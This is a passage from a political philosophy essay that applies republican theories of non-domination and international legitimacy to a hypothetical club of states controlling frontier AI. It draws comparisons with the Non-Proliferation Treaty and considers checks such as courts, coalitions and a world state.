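Ronzoni cites Laborde's earlier sketch of republican global justice (2010) as part of a recent turn towards using domination, rather than unequal shares of wealth, to explain what is wrong with the global order. This explanation does not necessarily imply that people owe foreigners as much economic equality as they owe their fellow citizens. In *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (2016), Lovett counts Laborde's sketch among the many republican works that deny such an equal duty. He disagrees with them, arguing that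 poverty and inequality are closely connected with domination, so republicans should consider them equally pressing at home and abroad.

Amodei's coalition would spread AI's economic benefits among its members. On the view that Lovett opposes, this might be acceptable as long as outsiders did not become so poor or weak that others could dominate them. If Lovett is right, the members would need a reason for sharing the gains with one another but not with the general's subjects, who did not choose him.

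### Domination without a dominator

Critics also argue that Pettit overlooks structural domination in his law of peoples. They say that he treats peoples as more separate than they are, overestimates what each can achieve within its own borders, and sees domination only where identifiable agents impose it, whether intentionally or through neglect.

Miikka Jaarte argues that a diffuse collection of people can dominate a state. Pettit has written that a dominating party is always an agent and never "just a system or network or whatever", but Jaarte offers capital flight as a counterexample. A government may drop a policy because investors would move their money abroad, though no single investor could do much harm and they are not acting as a team. Something similar could happen with AI if hundreds of firms each decided, for their own reasons, that a country's rules made it a bad place for data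 centres. Pettit recognises structural domination only in a derived sense, but he agrees that reform should often start with the structures.

The complaint about separateness may be the more damaging one in the general's case. He may have bought his surveillance system from a company in one member state and paid for it with a loan from another. Someone who asks only whether his state represents its people may miss this and conclude that the oppression is entirely domestic and that outsiders are either rescuers or bystanders. Gädeke cites Rainer Forst's description of "multiple domination", in which illegitimate governments and warlords dominate people while working with global powers that partly dominate those governments and warlords. A club that had equipped the general could hardly cite his behaviour as the reason his people have no complaint against it.

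### What are sovereign liberties?

Anyone with a claim against domination must still say which choices it protects. A people's claim protects its sovereign liberties, which by Pettit's rule must be open to every people at the same time.

The rule gives no people the liberty to interfere with others by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier offence. No people may one-sidedly exploit shared resources such as fish stocks or add to dangers such as climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. No state may oppress its own people either, whereas princes under the Westphalian treaties of the seventeenth century could do more or less as they wished within their borders.

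Pettit does not list the sovereign liberties. He expects a list to emerge from long debate between states, and says that working out the range of these liberties is a major task for political theory. He has not said whether building frontier AI is one of them, so the argument that follows applies his rule to a new case.

Whether a people's freedom includes building frontier AI depends on how the choice is described. There can be no sovereign liberty to lead in AI, because peoples cannot all be ahead of one another. But every people could be free to build systems of a certain capability, and to try to lead, as every shopkeeper is free to try to attract the most customers. Pettit notes that one legal system might let everyone compete for the upper hand, while another might regulate the competition severely. Either could satisfy the rule, as long as it treated everyone alike.

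### The argument for equal terms

Suppose that nobody knows how to control the most capable systems, and that each project carries a 2 per cent chance per year of a global disaster. (The figures here are invented.) If twenty countries each ran a project and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Peoples could not all exercise this choice at once, and even a single project would seriously endanger everyone else. So no people, including the members of the club, has the liberty to build such a system.

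Now suppose that the same systems are safe if inspectors can examine the data centres and stop a project that fails its tests. Every people can then build under inspection without endangering the others, so they all have the liberty to build on the same terms. Those terms include inspection, so the club cannot inspect outsiders' projects while exempting its own.

An intermediate case is more awkward. If supervision reduces the risk from each project to 0.1 per cent per year, and the world will accept about 0.5 per cent in total, there is room for five projects but not for twenty. That limit does not by itself justify a club of five, because it does not determine who should have the projects. The case resembles a fishery that can support only a certain catch, where Pettit objects to one-sided exploitation. Countries could run the projects jointly, take turns or draw lots, or some could give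 up their share in return for guaranteed access. The rule seems to exclude five states taking all the places and telling everyone else that none are left. Nor could those five decide on their own that 0.5 per cent was acceptable, since everyone would bear the risk.

Almost everything a state does imposes some risk on others, so the rule cannot require complete safety. It needs a threshold of acceptable risk, and the argument requires that threshold to be the same for members and outsiders, wherever it is set.

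The conclusion is also limited, because a country could be free to build frontier AI without being able to afford the chips. Pettit says that peoples need protection in their sovereign liberties and "perhaps" resourcing, which leaves open whether richer states must help. If they need not, it could still turn out under equal terms that only four or five states built frontier AI. The others could not complain of being excluded from building it, though they might still be at the mercy of the states that had.

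Equal terms can include a rule against using AI to oppress one's own population, because Pettit's list of exclusions already contains one. The general would break this rule, but so would a member state that used its models to track peaceful protesters, and the club would have to treat both the same way. If Gädeke is right, the club would also have to keep a place open for whatever government the general's people chose next.

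### Can the club justify exempting itself?

A club that builds frontier AI while forbidding others to do so needs a reason that applies only to its members.

The club might say that its members are competent, because they have experienced engineers and secure data centres, while a country starting from nothing would make mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for a licensing test, like the one for airline pilots, and such a test could fairly have unequal results. But it supports letting any country that passes build frontier AI, not restricting building to a fixed list of members. The members would also have to take the test, and stop building if they failed. They could not be the only examiners, since they would benefit from failing their competitors.

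Amodei's argument is more about security. If AI becomes the main source of military power, democracies need the best systems to defend themselves against regimes that would use AI for conquest. But many excluded states could make the same argument. If the club included India but not Pakistan, Pakistan would have at least as much reason as India to want frontier AI for its defence, since weak states usually have more to fear than strong ones.

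A better version of the argument is that the world is safer with few holders, because a war or an accident could begin in fewer ways. That may be true, but like the limit on projects it doesn't determine who the holders should be. The members could add that stopping would be dangerous while a rival might secretly continue. This does favour the existing holders, but only until each can verify that the others have stopped, so members who rely on it should be working hard on verification. The danger also gives them no reason to prevent an outsider from building under the same inspections they accept.

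Being first is the reason that most obviously applies only to members. They paid for the research and took the risks, and nobody else helped. This is a fair argument for letting them keep what they made or charge for it, but it does not show that they may stop others from making their own. A family that was the first to fish in a bay may own its boats and nets, but it does not own the fish it hasn't caught. In practice, states that already have frontier AI are also much harder to stop than states that don't, but that reflects their power, which is what outsiders are complaining about.

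Finally, a coalition like Amodei's might justify itself by saying that its members are democracies. Pettit's restriction gives representative states a claim to protection from domination that the general's state lacks, but it doesn't entitle them to dominate others. Nor does an American election give people in the general's country any control over the US government. The justification would also fail to explain leaving out Brazil, which is a democracy too.

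Competence and security can therefore justify strict rules. Security may also justify some inequality while the members arrange to end it, but neither reason supports a permanent exemption.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have already made one large bargain in which a few of them keep a dangerous technology and the rest give it up. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968, and nearly every state has joined. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of its competence or behaviour. Those states are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it has stayed outside.

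The duties are unequal too. Article II forbids the other parties to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material. The five have neither duty under the treaty. In return, Article IV recognises the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination.

Article VI does most to answer the complaint about equal terms, because it commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty therefore treats the five states' exemption as something to negotiate away, not as a permanent entitlement for having been first. But Article VI has no deadline or penalty, and more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. Given that record, a promise by a club of AI states to open its membership "in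 due course" would deserve some suspicion.

The treaty is much better than an imposed ban in that states agreed to it. Article X also lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state bound in this way is rather like Andrea with her alcohol cupboard, since it accepted the limit and can end it. A country that cannot buy chips because all the suppliers have agreed to refuse has usually not accepted that limit, and it cannot end it by giving notice.

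The right to withdraw gives a state limited protection, because the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty privileges can still have power over it after it leaves. A withdrawing state has to notify the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five has a permanent seat and a veto. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. There were good reasons for the sanctions, but they show that leaving the treaty did not free North Korea from the five states' power. The other states can't easily change the terms either, because Article VIII requires every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to approve an amendment.

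A club that copied this bargain for AI would face another problem with its equivalent of Article IV. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still own a power station, and a fuelled reactor can run for a year or more without the supplier's help. A country that gave up building frontier AI in return for access to the club's models might use them over the internet, and could then lose access much faster. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the American order in June.

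## Should non-domination be a minimum condition or one aim among several?

People who agree that a well-meaning club dominates outsiders may still disagree about how strict the non-domination requirement should be. Some might think that better medicine or a lower risk of war could outweigh the domination. Others might think that no benefit could make the club acceptable until outsiders had some control over it.

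Non-domination can be understood in at least three ways. If it is a condition, a club that dominates any people is illegitimate, whatever good it does. If it is a threshold, a club may hold some unchecked power over outsiders, up to a limit. If it is an aim, a club may dominate some peoples if that leaves less domination in the world overall.

Suppose we could score domination from 0 to 10. (Nobody can, and all the figures here are invented.) An aggressive power dominates four of the ten small countries near it, at 8 each, and has no hold over the other six, so the total is 32. A club offers to protect all ten, but they would come to depend on its models, which would put each country at 3 and the total at 30. If non-domination is an aim, the club is very slightly better than no club. If it is a condition that allows no domination at all, the club fails. If it is a threshold, the club passes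 with a limit of 4 per country and fails with a limit of 2.

Now suppose the club could free nine of the countries completely by taking total control of the tenth, where it wants to put its military bases. The total falls to 10, so anyone who cares only about the total should greatly prefer this plan. On the other two readings the plan is unacceptable, because it frees nine countries by dominating the tenth.

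Pettit doesn't require existing institutions to achieve non-domination fully. He calls his global ideals "relatively utopian", since the actual world falls far short of them, and says that for now people may have to settle for "a certain threshold of approximation". He is writing there about citizens' control over their own states, but applying the point to relations between states is a small extension, because he thinks there is also no abstract measure of how much protection a people needs from outsiders, and uses the straight-talk test instead. That test ignores obstacles to frank dealing that nobody could remedy even in the long run, so Luxembourg isn't unfree just because it will always be smaller than Brazil.

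Pettit sometimes treats non-domination as an aim too, since he thinks other considerations can outweigh the objection to dominating a state. Gädeke reports that these include protecting the state's own subjects and people it dominates abroad. So if a dictator were using AI to terrorise a neighbouring population, Pettit could accept that a club should dominate the dictator's state to stop him.

Pettit's work also has a stricter side. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he considers whether a state's legitimacy could rest on the benefits it provides, on its merits, or on the character of its will. He prefers the last, which requires that the state's will not be dominating, and argues that only an approach based on control secures this. He is writing about states and their members. If the argument carried over to a club, cheap medicine and good intentions would not help to make it legitimate.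 The two sides are compatible because one can hold that only control makes power legitimate and also accept that real institutions will achieve that control only roughly.

### One club and several minimums

Consider a hypothetical club of five democracies with a joint council. The club sells its best models at cost to hospitals and schools everywhere, publishes its safety tests, and has never threatened anyone. But the council can withdraw a model from any country by majority vote, on the day of the vote and without giving reasons. Countries outside the club can neither vote nor appeal, and many of their hospitals can no longer manage without the models.

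This club meets a minimum condition of non-interference, but it would no longer do so if it withdrew a model to punish a country for some policy.

However, Gädeke says that self-determination understood as non-domination is both stronger and weaker than the traditional kind, which is based on non-interference. It is stronger because it applies even to an unused capacity to interfere. It is weaker because it doesn't require complete independence, only that common institutions regulate how peoples affect one another. For example, a world body might give every people an equal and effective say and have the power to shut down a dangerous data centre in any of their countries. It would interfere a good deal but might dominate nobody. A strict defender of non-interference would therefore prefer the club of five, while a republican would prefer the world body.

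John Rawls set a different minimum in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the best-known liberal theory of international justice. He held that liberal peoples should treat undemocratic peoples as equals if they are "decent". A decent people is not aggressive, respects basic human rights, and has a legal system that its officials sincerely believe serves the common good. It also consults its members through the groups they belong to, though they need not have equal votes. Rawls's principles for relations between peoples include respecting one another's independence, keeping treaties, not intervening, and helping societies too poor to sustain decent institutions.

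The benevolent club probably passes this test too. Its members are liberal democracies, it keeps its contracts, and its cheap models may count as assistance. Rawls asks that cooperation between peoples be fair, so he could object to unfair terms of trade, but his theory contains no general objection to unused power.

Rawls's tolerance of decent but undemocratic states doesn't show that the club may govern outsiders, even if its council heard their views and answered their objections before deciding. The council would then govern outsiders much as such a state governs its members. But Rawls tolerates such a state because the arrangement belongs to that people, whereas foreigners would set up the club's arrangement.

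### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a minimum standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning that its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to get others to follow them, and that those others have some moral reason to comply, or at least not to obstruct, even when they dislike a particular rule. This standard is at least relevant to the club described here, because the club sets terms and can enforce them by cutting countries off. A club that merely sold software might not claim such authority.

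They reject three simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, since many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states is better, but it does little for people in other states, whose interests democratic governments tend to neglect. Global democracy would solve this problem, but the world has no common public or political structure to sustain it.

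Their own standard is more complicated. *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Karlsson Schaffer, 2010), a critical discussion, divides it into three parts. The first is the ongoing consent of democratic states. The second is a set of substantive criteria, such as not violating basic human rights. The third is epistemic and concerns what people can find out about the institution and whether they can use it to challenge the institution's actions.

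The human-rights criterion is deliberately modest. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery and forced occupations. The benevolent club meets this easily. It might still meet it if it stopped supplying a poor country's hospitals, because Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution must provide something just because it could and nobody else does. But withdrawing a system after a hospital has retrained its staff around it is surely different from never supplying it. Even if the club had no duty to supply the system, it shouldn't withdraw it while the hospital depends on it.

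Two further criteria concern performance. There must be no feasible and acceptable alternative that would provide significantly greater benefits without an excessively burdensome transition, and the institution must not depart egregiously from its own procedures and goals. As an example of such a departure, they cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the IMF repeatedly relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The club would have the same problem if it promised equal treatment and then overlooked its allies' breaches of the terms.

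The club does well so far, but its difficulties start with consent. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it, though a few may hold out. The excluded democracies have all signed contracts with the club, but consent has to be substantially voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy's participation in the WTO is voluntary in this sense, because it would lose so much by staying out. A democracy whose hospitals need the club is in much the same position.

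The club also fails on accountability, which has three elements: standards, information about whether officials are meeting them, and someone able to penalize officials who aren't. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the World Bank has traditionally had all three but has mostly answered to its largest donors. Similarly, the club's officials answer to five governments. A legitimate institution must also let people challenge the terms of accountability, including who may hold it to account and whose interests count. It must publicly justify its more important and controversial decisions and help critics respond in time, which a council that gives no reasons doesn't do.

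The club could fix much of this without giving up its power to withdraw the models. It could explain its decisions, answer critics, open its records to independent organisations, and ask the excluded democracies to reaffirm their consent every few years. Its members' parliaments could punish officials who ignored the rules. Buchanan and Keohane might then consider the club legitimate, but on Pettit's account it would still dominate the excluded countries, because the council could cut any of them off within a day. The two verdicts would converge if those countries could themselves impose serious penalties on the council, because they would then have some control over it.

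| Minimum | Club as described | After it explains itself and answers critics |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Passes | Passes |
| Rawls's principles | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Human-rights floor alone | Passes | Passes |
| Buchanan and Keohane's full standard | Fails on accountability, doubtful on consent | Might pass |
| Non-domination as a threshold | Probably fails | Depends on how much outsiders still have to fear |
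| Non-domination as a condition | Fails | Fails |

### Is the condition too strict?

If non-domination is a minimum condition, many of the institutions that now govern the world would fail it. A state has to join the WTO to take part effectively in world trade, and must then accept many intrusive rules. The IMF can demand economic reforms from a country that urgently needs a loan. The Security Council's blacklists affect individuals who have no say in its decisions. Because almost every other institution would fail the condition too, we would learn little about a club of AI states by finding that it fails.

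Pettit thinks such bodies can dominate a people, but he is fairly optimistic about them in practice. According to Gädeke, he finds them "relatively accountable and non-arbitrary", because membership is voluntary, member states want to know how their money is spent, and campaigning organisations can contest decisions. Gädeke is less confident, as are Buchanan and Keohane, whose point about the WTO counts directly against the claim that membership is voluntary. Even if Pettit is right, his reasons hardly apply to a club that excludes the countries it affects, because those countries don't fund it and so have no money to withhold.

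Buchanan and Keohane also argue more generally against setting the minimum too high. People disagree deeply about what justice requires, so if each person supports only institutions that meet their own idea of it, they will rarely support the same one. Even if they agreed, refusing to support imperfect institutions would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs institutions that work. Buchanan and Keohane call this making "the best the enemy of the good". In their view, calling a flawed institution legitimate means that people should reform it rather than reject it.

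This is a good argument against requiring full justice, but non-domination between peoples is a narrower demand. Peoples who disagree about taxes, religion and the family could all object to living at another's mercy. The stronger part of the argument is the practical point that an imperfect institution may do a lot of good while people improve it.

They add that weak states usually have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting without its constraints. This supports an imperfect body that weak states can join, where they would at least have the advantage of numbers. It gives much less support to a club that excludes them, since the members' obligations to one another may not constrain how they treat outsiders.

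The danger of delay is harder to dismiss. Suppose that unsupervised AI projects carry a 2 per cent chance per year of a global disaster, that a club could reduce this to 0.5 per cent, and that it would take six years to design a club that outsiders could control. If the years are independent, the chance of disaster during the wait is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4 per cent. With an unchecked club, it is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3 per cent. Waiting would therefore add roughly 8 percentage points of risk, which the excluded peoples would bear too.

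A defender of the condition could answer that six years would bring risks other than a disaster. The club would be making its excluded customers more dependent, and might be much less willing to share control at the end than at the beginning. That is a reason to agree at the start on the transfer of control, but on these figures it hardly justifies having no club in the meantime.

### What a weaker minimum allows

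A club could respect basic human rights for fifty years while using its power over other countries every week. It could raise the prices it charges a country because of a new tax, delay an upgrade after an unwelcome vote at the United Nations, or hint that a certain candidate for prime minister would be bad for relations. None of this would necessarily threaten anyone's physical security or subsistence. Buchanan and Keohane concede that requiring respect for basic human rights doesn't resolve the common complaint that rich countries unfairly dominate global institutions, which is partly why they add their other requirements.

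A non-interference minimum would prohibit the penalties. But if the club alone decides whether to observe it, the excluded countries depend on the club's goodwill for that protection too. The main republican objection to every minimum that covers only conduct is that a club can meet it fully and still be free to stop next year.

Explaining decisions in public makes it harder to abuse power quietly. It works best when the people who hear the explanation can act on it, but voters in the member states might not care much what happens to a hospital abroad. Public reasons would have given Europeans more to argue with in June 2026, but would not have enabled them to turn Fable 5 back on.

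A threshold seems more reasonable than either a condition that almost nothing meets or a floor that leaves the club's power untouched. It could distinguish between a country that could replace the club's models in a month and one that would need five years. But if the club's members set the threshold, they will be tempted to choose one that their current conduct just meets, and they could move it later. Outsiders would therefore need a real part in setting it.

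### Can preventing a catastrophe justify domination?

The members may reply that if an outsider's project could kill millions of people, it is better to dominate a few countries than to let that happen.

Gädeke rejects a similar trade, in which outsiders dominate a state to reduce domination within it. She argues that it would be very hard to weigh the domination of individuals against that of a whole people, across politics, economics and culture. She also argues that domination is a poor way to achieve any particular purpose, because the effects of a lasting power are much harder to predict than those of a single act. A club that acquired the power to stop dangerous AI projects in a country might later use it to protect its own companies.

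Her deeper objection is that even a good moral justification leaves power unchecked as long as the powerful party is the only judge of that justification.

She is right that domination for good reasons is still domination, but that doesn't mean it is never worth it. Suppose a sailor sees that his ship is about to hit the rocks, locks the drunken captain in a cabin and takes command. He has unchecked power over everyone on board for the rest of the night, and he was probably right to take it. The passengers can agree that he saved their lives and still object strongly if he is in command a week later. Pettit's description of domination as an evil that can be outweighed fits this case better than a flat prohibition does.

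So a catastrophe could justify domination, at least for a time, but it is much less clear when a club would be entitled to say that it faced one. Buchanan and Keohane offer a starting point. They allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might be legitimate despite failing one or two of their substantive criteria. This would require that there be no feasible and accessible alternative, that the situation without any institution be sufficiently grim, and that there be reason to believe the institution had the resources and political will to correct its failing. They add that the benefits must be of the right kind. Protecting basic human rights might excuse a lack of integrity, but gradually freeing trade would not excuse human-rights abuses.

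Applied to a club, this would rule out dominating anyone for the sake of faster economic growth. Preventing a pandemic might be a sufficient reason, if the club could show that the danger was real and that its power would reduce the danger. The club would also have to show that its power needed to be unchecked, which is usually harder.

In the earlier example, the club reduced the chance of disaster over six years from 11.4 to 3 per cent. Suppose that giving outsiders a quick appeal against its decisions would slow the club down, raising the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. The chance of disaster over six years would then be 1 − 0.994⁶, or about 3.5 per cent. On these figures, nearly all the reduction in risk comes from having the club, and leaving it unchecked adds only about half a percentage point. Half a percentage point is still a great deal when the risk is a global disaster, so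 the members might have a case for acting first in a real emergency and hearing the appeal afterwards, but not for refusing to hear it at all.

The justification also covers only the choices that create the danger. If a country's new data centre might produce a system that nobody can control, that may justify a power to stop the data centre, but not a power to switch off the country's hospitals, unless the club can show that nothing milder would work. The power should end when the danger does, or when someone finds a safer way to deal with it. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of political will is rather weak here, since republicans doubt that anyone should have to rely on a powerful party's willingness to reform itself.

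Finally, the members should not decide alone that they must keep their power, because they would benefit from that conclusion and the people they dominate would have to take their word for it. In an emergency the members might have to act on their own judgement for a few days. But if they ask other peoples to accept an arrangement lasting ten years, they have time to let those peoples' own experts examine the evidence. Some of the evidence might be too dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a virus, and the members would then need to find examiners both sides trust.

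## What kinds of check can hold powerful states?

A tenant can take her landlord to court, and if he ignores the judgment, bailiffs will eventually enforce it. This works even if he is far richer than she is, because the state is stronger than he is. Countries can sue one another too, but no police force enforces the rulings against them. An excluded people that wants more than a club's promises therefore needs some other way to stop the club, or at least to punish abuse.

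### Pettit's remedies

Pettit considers several remedies in his 2010 article. One is a world state, which could protect weak countries from strong ones much as a domestic state protects the tenant, but he thinks it is out of reach. He likewise assumes in his 2016 article that there will "continue to be many distinct states". He also rejects a kindly great power as a substitute, for the reasons given earlier.

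Pettit next considers international agencies, such as courts and United Nations bodies. He thinks states can keep these reasonably accountable, but the agencies are too weak to restrain a great power that doesn't want to comply. His example is Nicaragua's case against the United States.

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in 1984 it had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument, and refused to take any further part. In October 1985 it gave notice that it would stop accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The judges ruled on 27 June 1986 that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua reparations. Nicaragua then went to the Security Council, which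 can enforce the court's judgments, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. It never paid, and a later Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the case in 1991.

The court did its job, since it heard the weaker state and ruled against the stronger one. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for compliance by 94 votes to 3. But only the Security Council could have enforced the judgment, and the losing state had a veto there.

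Enforcement doesn't always require soldiers. *"Globalising Sovereignty"?* (2015) tests Pettit's assumptions against the practice of international law, mostly economic law. It cites three related awards from 2014, in which arbitrators ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos more than 50 billion dollars. Investors who hold such an award can ask courts in many other countries to seize the losing state's property there, so even a nuclear power risks losing property abroad. However, Russia has resisted payment for years, and the winners were wealthy investors rather than a weak state.

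Under World Trade Organization rules, a state that wins a case may impose trade penalties on the loser. This power is much more useful to the European Union than to a small island state. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to 21 million dollars a year, far too little to worry the US government. A strong state can also disable a court without defying its rulings. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that the body could no longer hear new cases.

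A tribunal for complaints against an AI club could fail in any of these ways. It would be much stronger if members had already given it control of something valuable, such as a deposit it could pay out without asking them again.

Pettit's third remedy is the growth of shared public reasons. Governments that argue in the same forums for decades come to accept certain considerations as relevant, even when they dispute how to apply them. A state that wants to coerce another must then justify itself in those terms or admit that it can't, and it may lose allies, customers and support at home if its justification is bad. The United States defended its actions in Nicaragua as collective self-defence of El Salvador, but the judges rejected that justification. In June 2026, the European Commission insisted that American restrictions must not discriminate, a principle that Washington often invokes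 itself. The restrictions ended within three weeks, but there is little evidence that the Commission's appeal was the reason.

Finally, Pettit says that weak states must act together. One small country's protest does a great power almost no harm, but forty together may be able to withhold votes, bases, markets or raw materials that it needs.

Countries might stick together out of what Ronzoni calls solidarity, which she defines as acting together against a common misfortune, as workers do in a strike, rather than helping someone else in trouble. It includes a good deal of enlightened self-interest, and countries could have it without feeling like one people or merging their governments. She says that republicans appealed to it when they fought Europe's old regimes in the nineteenth century, and that right-wing populists now mobilise a similar feeling with some success. She admits that governments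 start from mutual distrust, because some of them use the present system against one another, for instance by cutting taxes to attract each other's companies. A club could exploit this distrust by offering a new data centre to whichever country broke ranks first.

### Is a world state necessary?

Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, argues that republicans must go further than Pettit does. He takes two general ways to end domination from Pettit's early work. "Reciprocal power" gives the weaker party the means to defend itself, and "constitutional provision" sets an authority over both parties.

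Wood first tries to imagine reciprocal power between countries. Fletcher's old proposal was to fortify mountain passes, since forts help a country defend itself but are useless for conquest. Wood replies that modern armies also have tanks and aircraft, and that a country safe behind its forts might use them more boldly abroad. Research on cyber-defence often helps attackers as well. Even a country that nobody could invade would remain exposed to embargoes, and to companies that make poor countries bid against one another for a factory. Wood concludes that the strategy defeats itself, because the only complete solution would be to break up the large states until all were about equal, which would mean dominating everyone who didn't want their country broken up.

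This objection is stronger against equality than against reciprocal power in general. By Wood's own account, freedom requires that nobody can interfere without an assured penalty, and a weaker party can sometimes impose one. A state with a few dozen nuclear warheads is much weaker than the United States, but it can still deter an American invasion. Wood does show that a penalty for one kind of interference leaves other kinds open, since the warheads will not help much in a dispute over data centres.

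He then considers Kant's league of nations, whose members join and leave freely and may not coerce one another. If every country belonged and sincerely followed the strictest republican principles, all would enjoy a great deal of latitude, but only its own politics would hold each country to those principles. Wood sees no difference in kind between a weak member and a slave whose master leaves him alone. He accepts that the prestige a member would lose by misbehaving makes interference less attractive, but he doesn't think it provides a guarantee.

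The remaining option is a global state, and Wood's version is minimal. It would give every country the same sovereign liberties and command the forces needed to protect them. It would also tax its members enough to keep the poorest from becoming so destitute that others could exploit them. Countries could contest its decisions through courts, protest and the press, and would otherwise govern themselves, much like the American states in the early years of the union. Wood says that Pettit resists a global state mainly because he thinks governments owe special duties to their own citizens. Wood thinks these duties would survive, because countries could remain as selfish as they liked provided they dominated nobody.

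It is harder to say who would control the global state. Wood's answer to "who watches the watchmen" is "those being watched", through the same courts, protests and newspapers. But if the global state lost a case in its own court and ignored the ruling, its members would need enough combined strength to resist it, as citizens do against their own government in Pettit's account. That strength is a form of the reciprocal power that Wood rejected, and the members wouldn't have it if they had handed over all their armed forces.

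Wood admits that starting would be difficult, and suggests beginning with a core of countries that already trust one another, such as the members of NATO. Neighbouring countries would then want to join, because they could influence this huge power only from inside. In a note, he concedes that domination might increase at this stage, but says the increase should soon pass if nothing bars outsiders from entering. A club that chooses its members does not meet this condition. Wood also doubts that superpowers would join, because they have the most to lose.

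### Alternatives to a single sovereign

José Luis Martí also defends a global republic, but a deeply decentralised one. Martí (2012), in *Política y bien común global*, asks whether the conditions for a genuinely global politics already exist. He finds that there are global common goods, that problems connected with them require joint decisions and action, and that people inevitably disagree about what to do. He therefore starts from problems that countries share, not from protection against one another, as Wood does. The risk that an uncontrolled AI system might harm everyone looks like such a problem. But decentralisation would help less here than it does with schools or policing. If the centre of a global republic kept only a few powers, control over the most dangerous AI would probably be one of them.

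James Bohman wants global democracy without anyone at the top. In *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), he rejects the idea of a single world people and describes many overlapping peoples, or *dêmoi*, of which states would be only one kind. A nurse might belong to a city, a country and a network of patients and medical staff across thirty countries, and might also claim human rights before an international court as a human being. Núñez Donald (2023) groups his proposal with Martí's as republican attempts to democratise global institutions through public deliberation.

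Bohman's most distinctive idea is that democracy requires, at minimum, the power to initiate deliberation. A slave may give his opinion when his master asks for it, but he cannot put anything on the agenda himself. So a club that consulted outsiders every month, but only on questions it had written, would fail Bohman's standard. Outsiders would also have to be able to raise their own questions, such as why the club had a right to withdraw models at all, and get them decided.

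Bohman expects the pressure to come partly from what he calls distributed publics, which people form through networks like the internet. For example, hospital staff in many countries could pool their records of interrupted AI services and show that the interruptions followed political quarrels, a pattern that each health ministry might have missed on its own. But the staff would still need an institution that had to respond. Bohman himself says that a public gains power over decisions only when it has some standing in an institution's procedures.

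Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) looks more directly at force. He says that people need protection from two opposite dangers, anarchy and hierarchy, and that the republican answer to both is mutual restraint. In his main example, the American union before the Civil War, the states kept their own militias and bound themselves to one another through a divided central government. How much restraint people need depends on how easily they can do one another serious harm, which changes with technology. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made states around the world so dangerous to one another that they now need to bind one another globally.

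Critics have complained that he tells American history as a triumph. The union that restrained its member states so well also protected slavery and took the land of Native American nations. This is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI club, whose members might bind one another with elaborate rules and leave outsiders as exposed as before.

Ronzoni's 2017 essay on global institutions is subtitled "Three Desiderata in Tension", and her later work helps explain the tension. Global institutions must be strong enough to stop powerful states and companies from dominating peoples, but they must not take over the powers that peoples need to govern themselves. Citizens must also be able to see how decisions are made and care enough to monitor them, which is much easier when institutions are simple and local.

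These demands would conflict in an agency that inspected data centres. To check a great power, it would need its own experts, a large budget and the authority to enter buildings uninvited. Countries would then reasonably fear the agency, and might insist on regional branches, an appeals court and a right for national parliaments to object. Each of these might be sensible, but after a few years hardly anyone outside the agency would understand who had decided what. Putting a single director in charge would make its decisions easier to follow, but would also make the agency more dangerous. Ronzoni thinks neither a distant world government nor a sprawling system of many levels can satisfy republicans, which is a problem for both Bohman and Wood. The limited joint government she favours reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

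### Combining against a club that is far ahead

All of these mechanisms depend on the weaker side having some strength of its own, even if only when its members act together. A large lead in AI could undermine that strength, and a growing lead could undermine a check that worked when countries agreed to it.

If the United States and China really have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, other states could not match a joint club of the two by pooling their computers, because everyone else together has only about a ninth as much. If the pair's capacity doubled every year and everyone else's doubled every eighteen months (both rates are invented for illustration), that would fall to an eighteenth in three years. A joint club of those two is the most extreme case, and their rivalry makes it unlikely.

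Whether outsiders need to match the club's capability depends on the power they are trying to resist. A country that loses access to a model needs only a substitute that does the job. If a shared model two years behind the club's can read X-rays reliably, a hospital that runs it on its own machines can manage. In cyberwarfare, the outcome depends on how each side's tools compare. A defence that would have stopped every attacker in 2026 may be worthless against a system that finds flaws the defender's tools miss. So outsiders who combine could protect themselves fairly well against a cut-off but quite badly against an intrusion, even with the same gap in capability. A cut-off would also become harder to survive if doctors came to rely on things that only the newest models could do.

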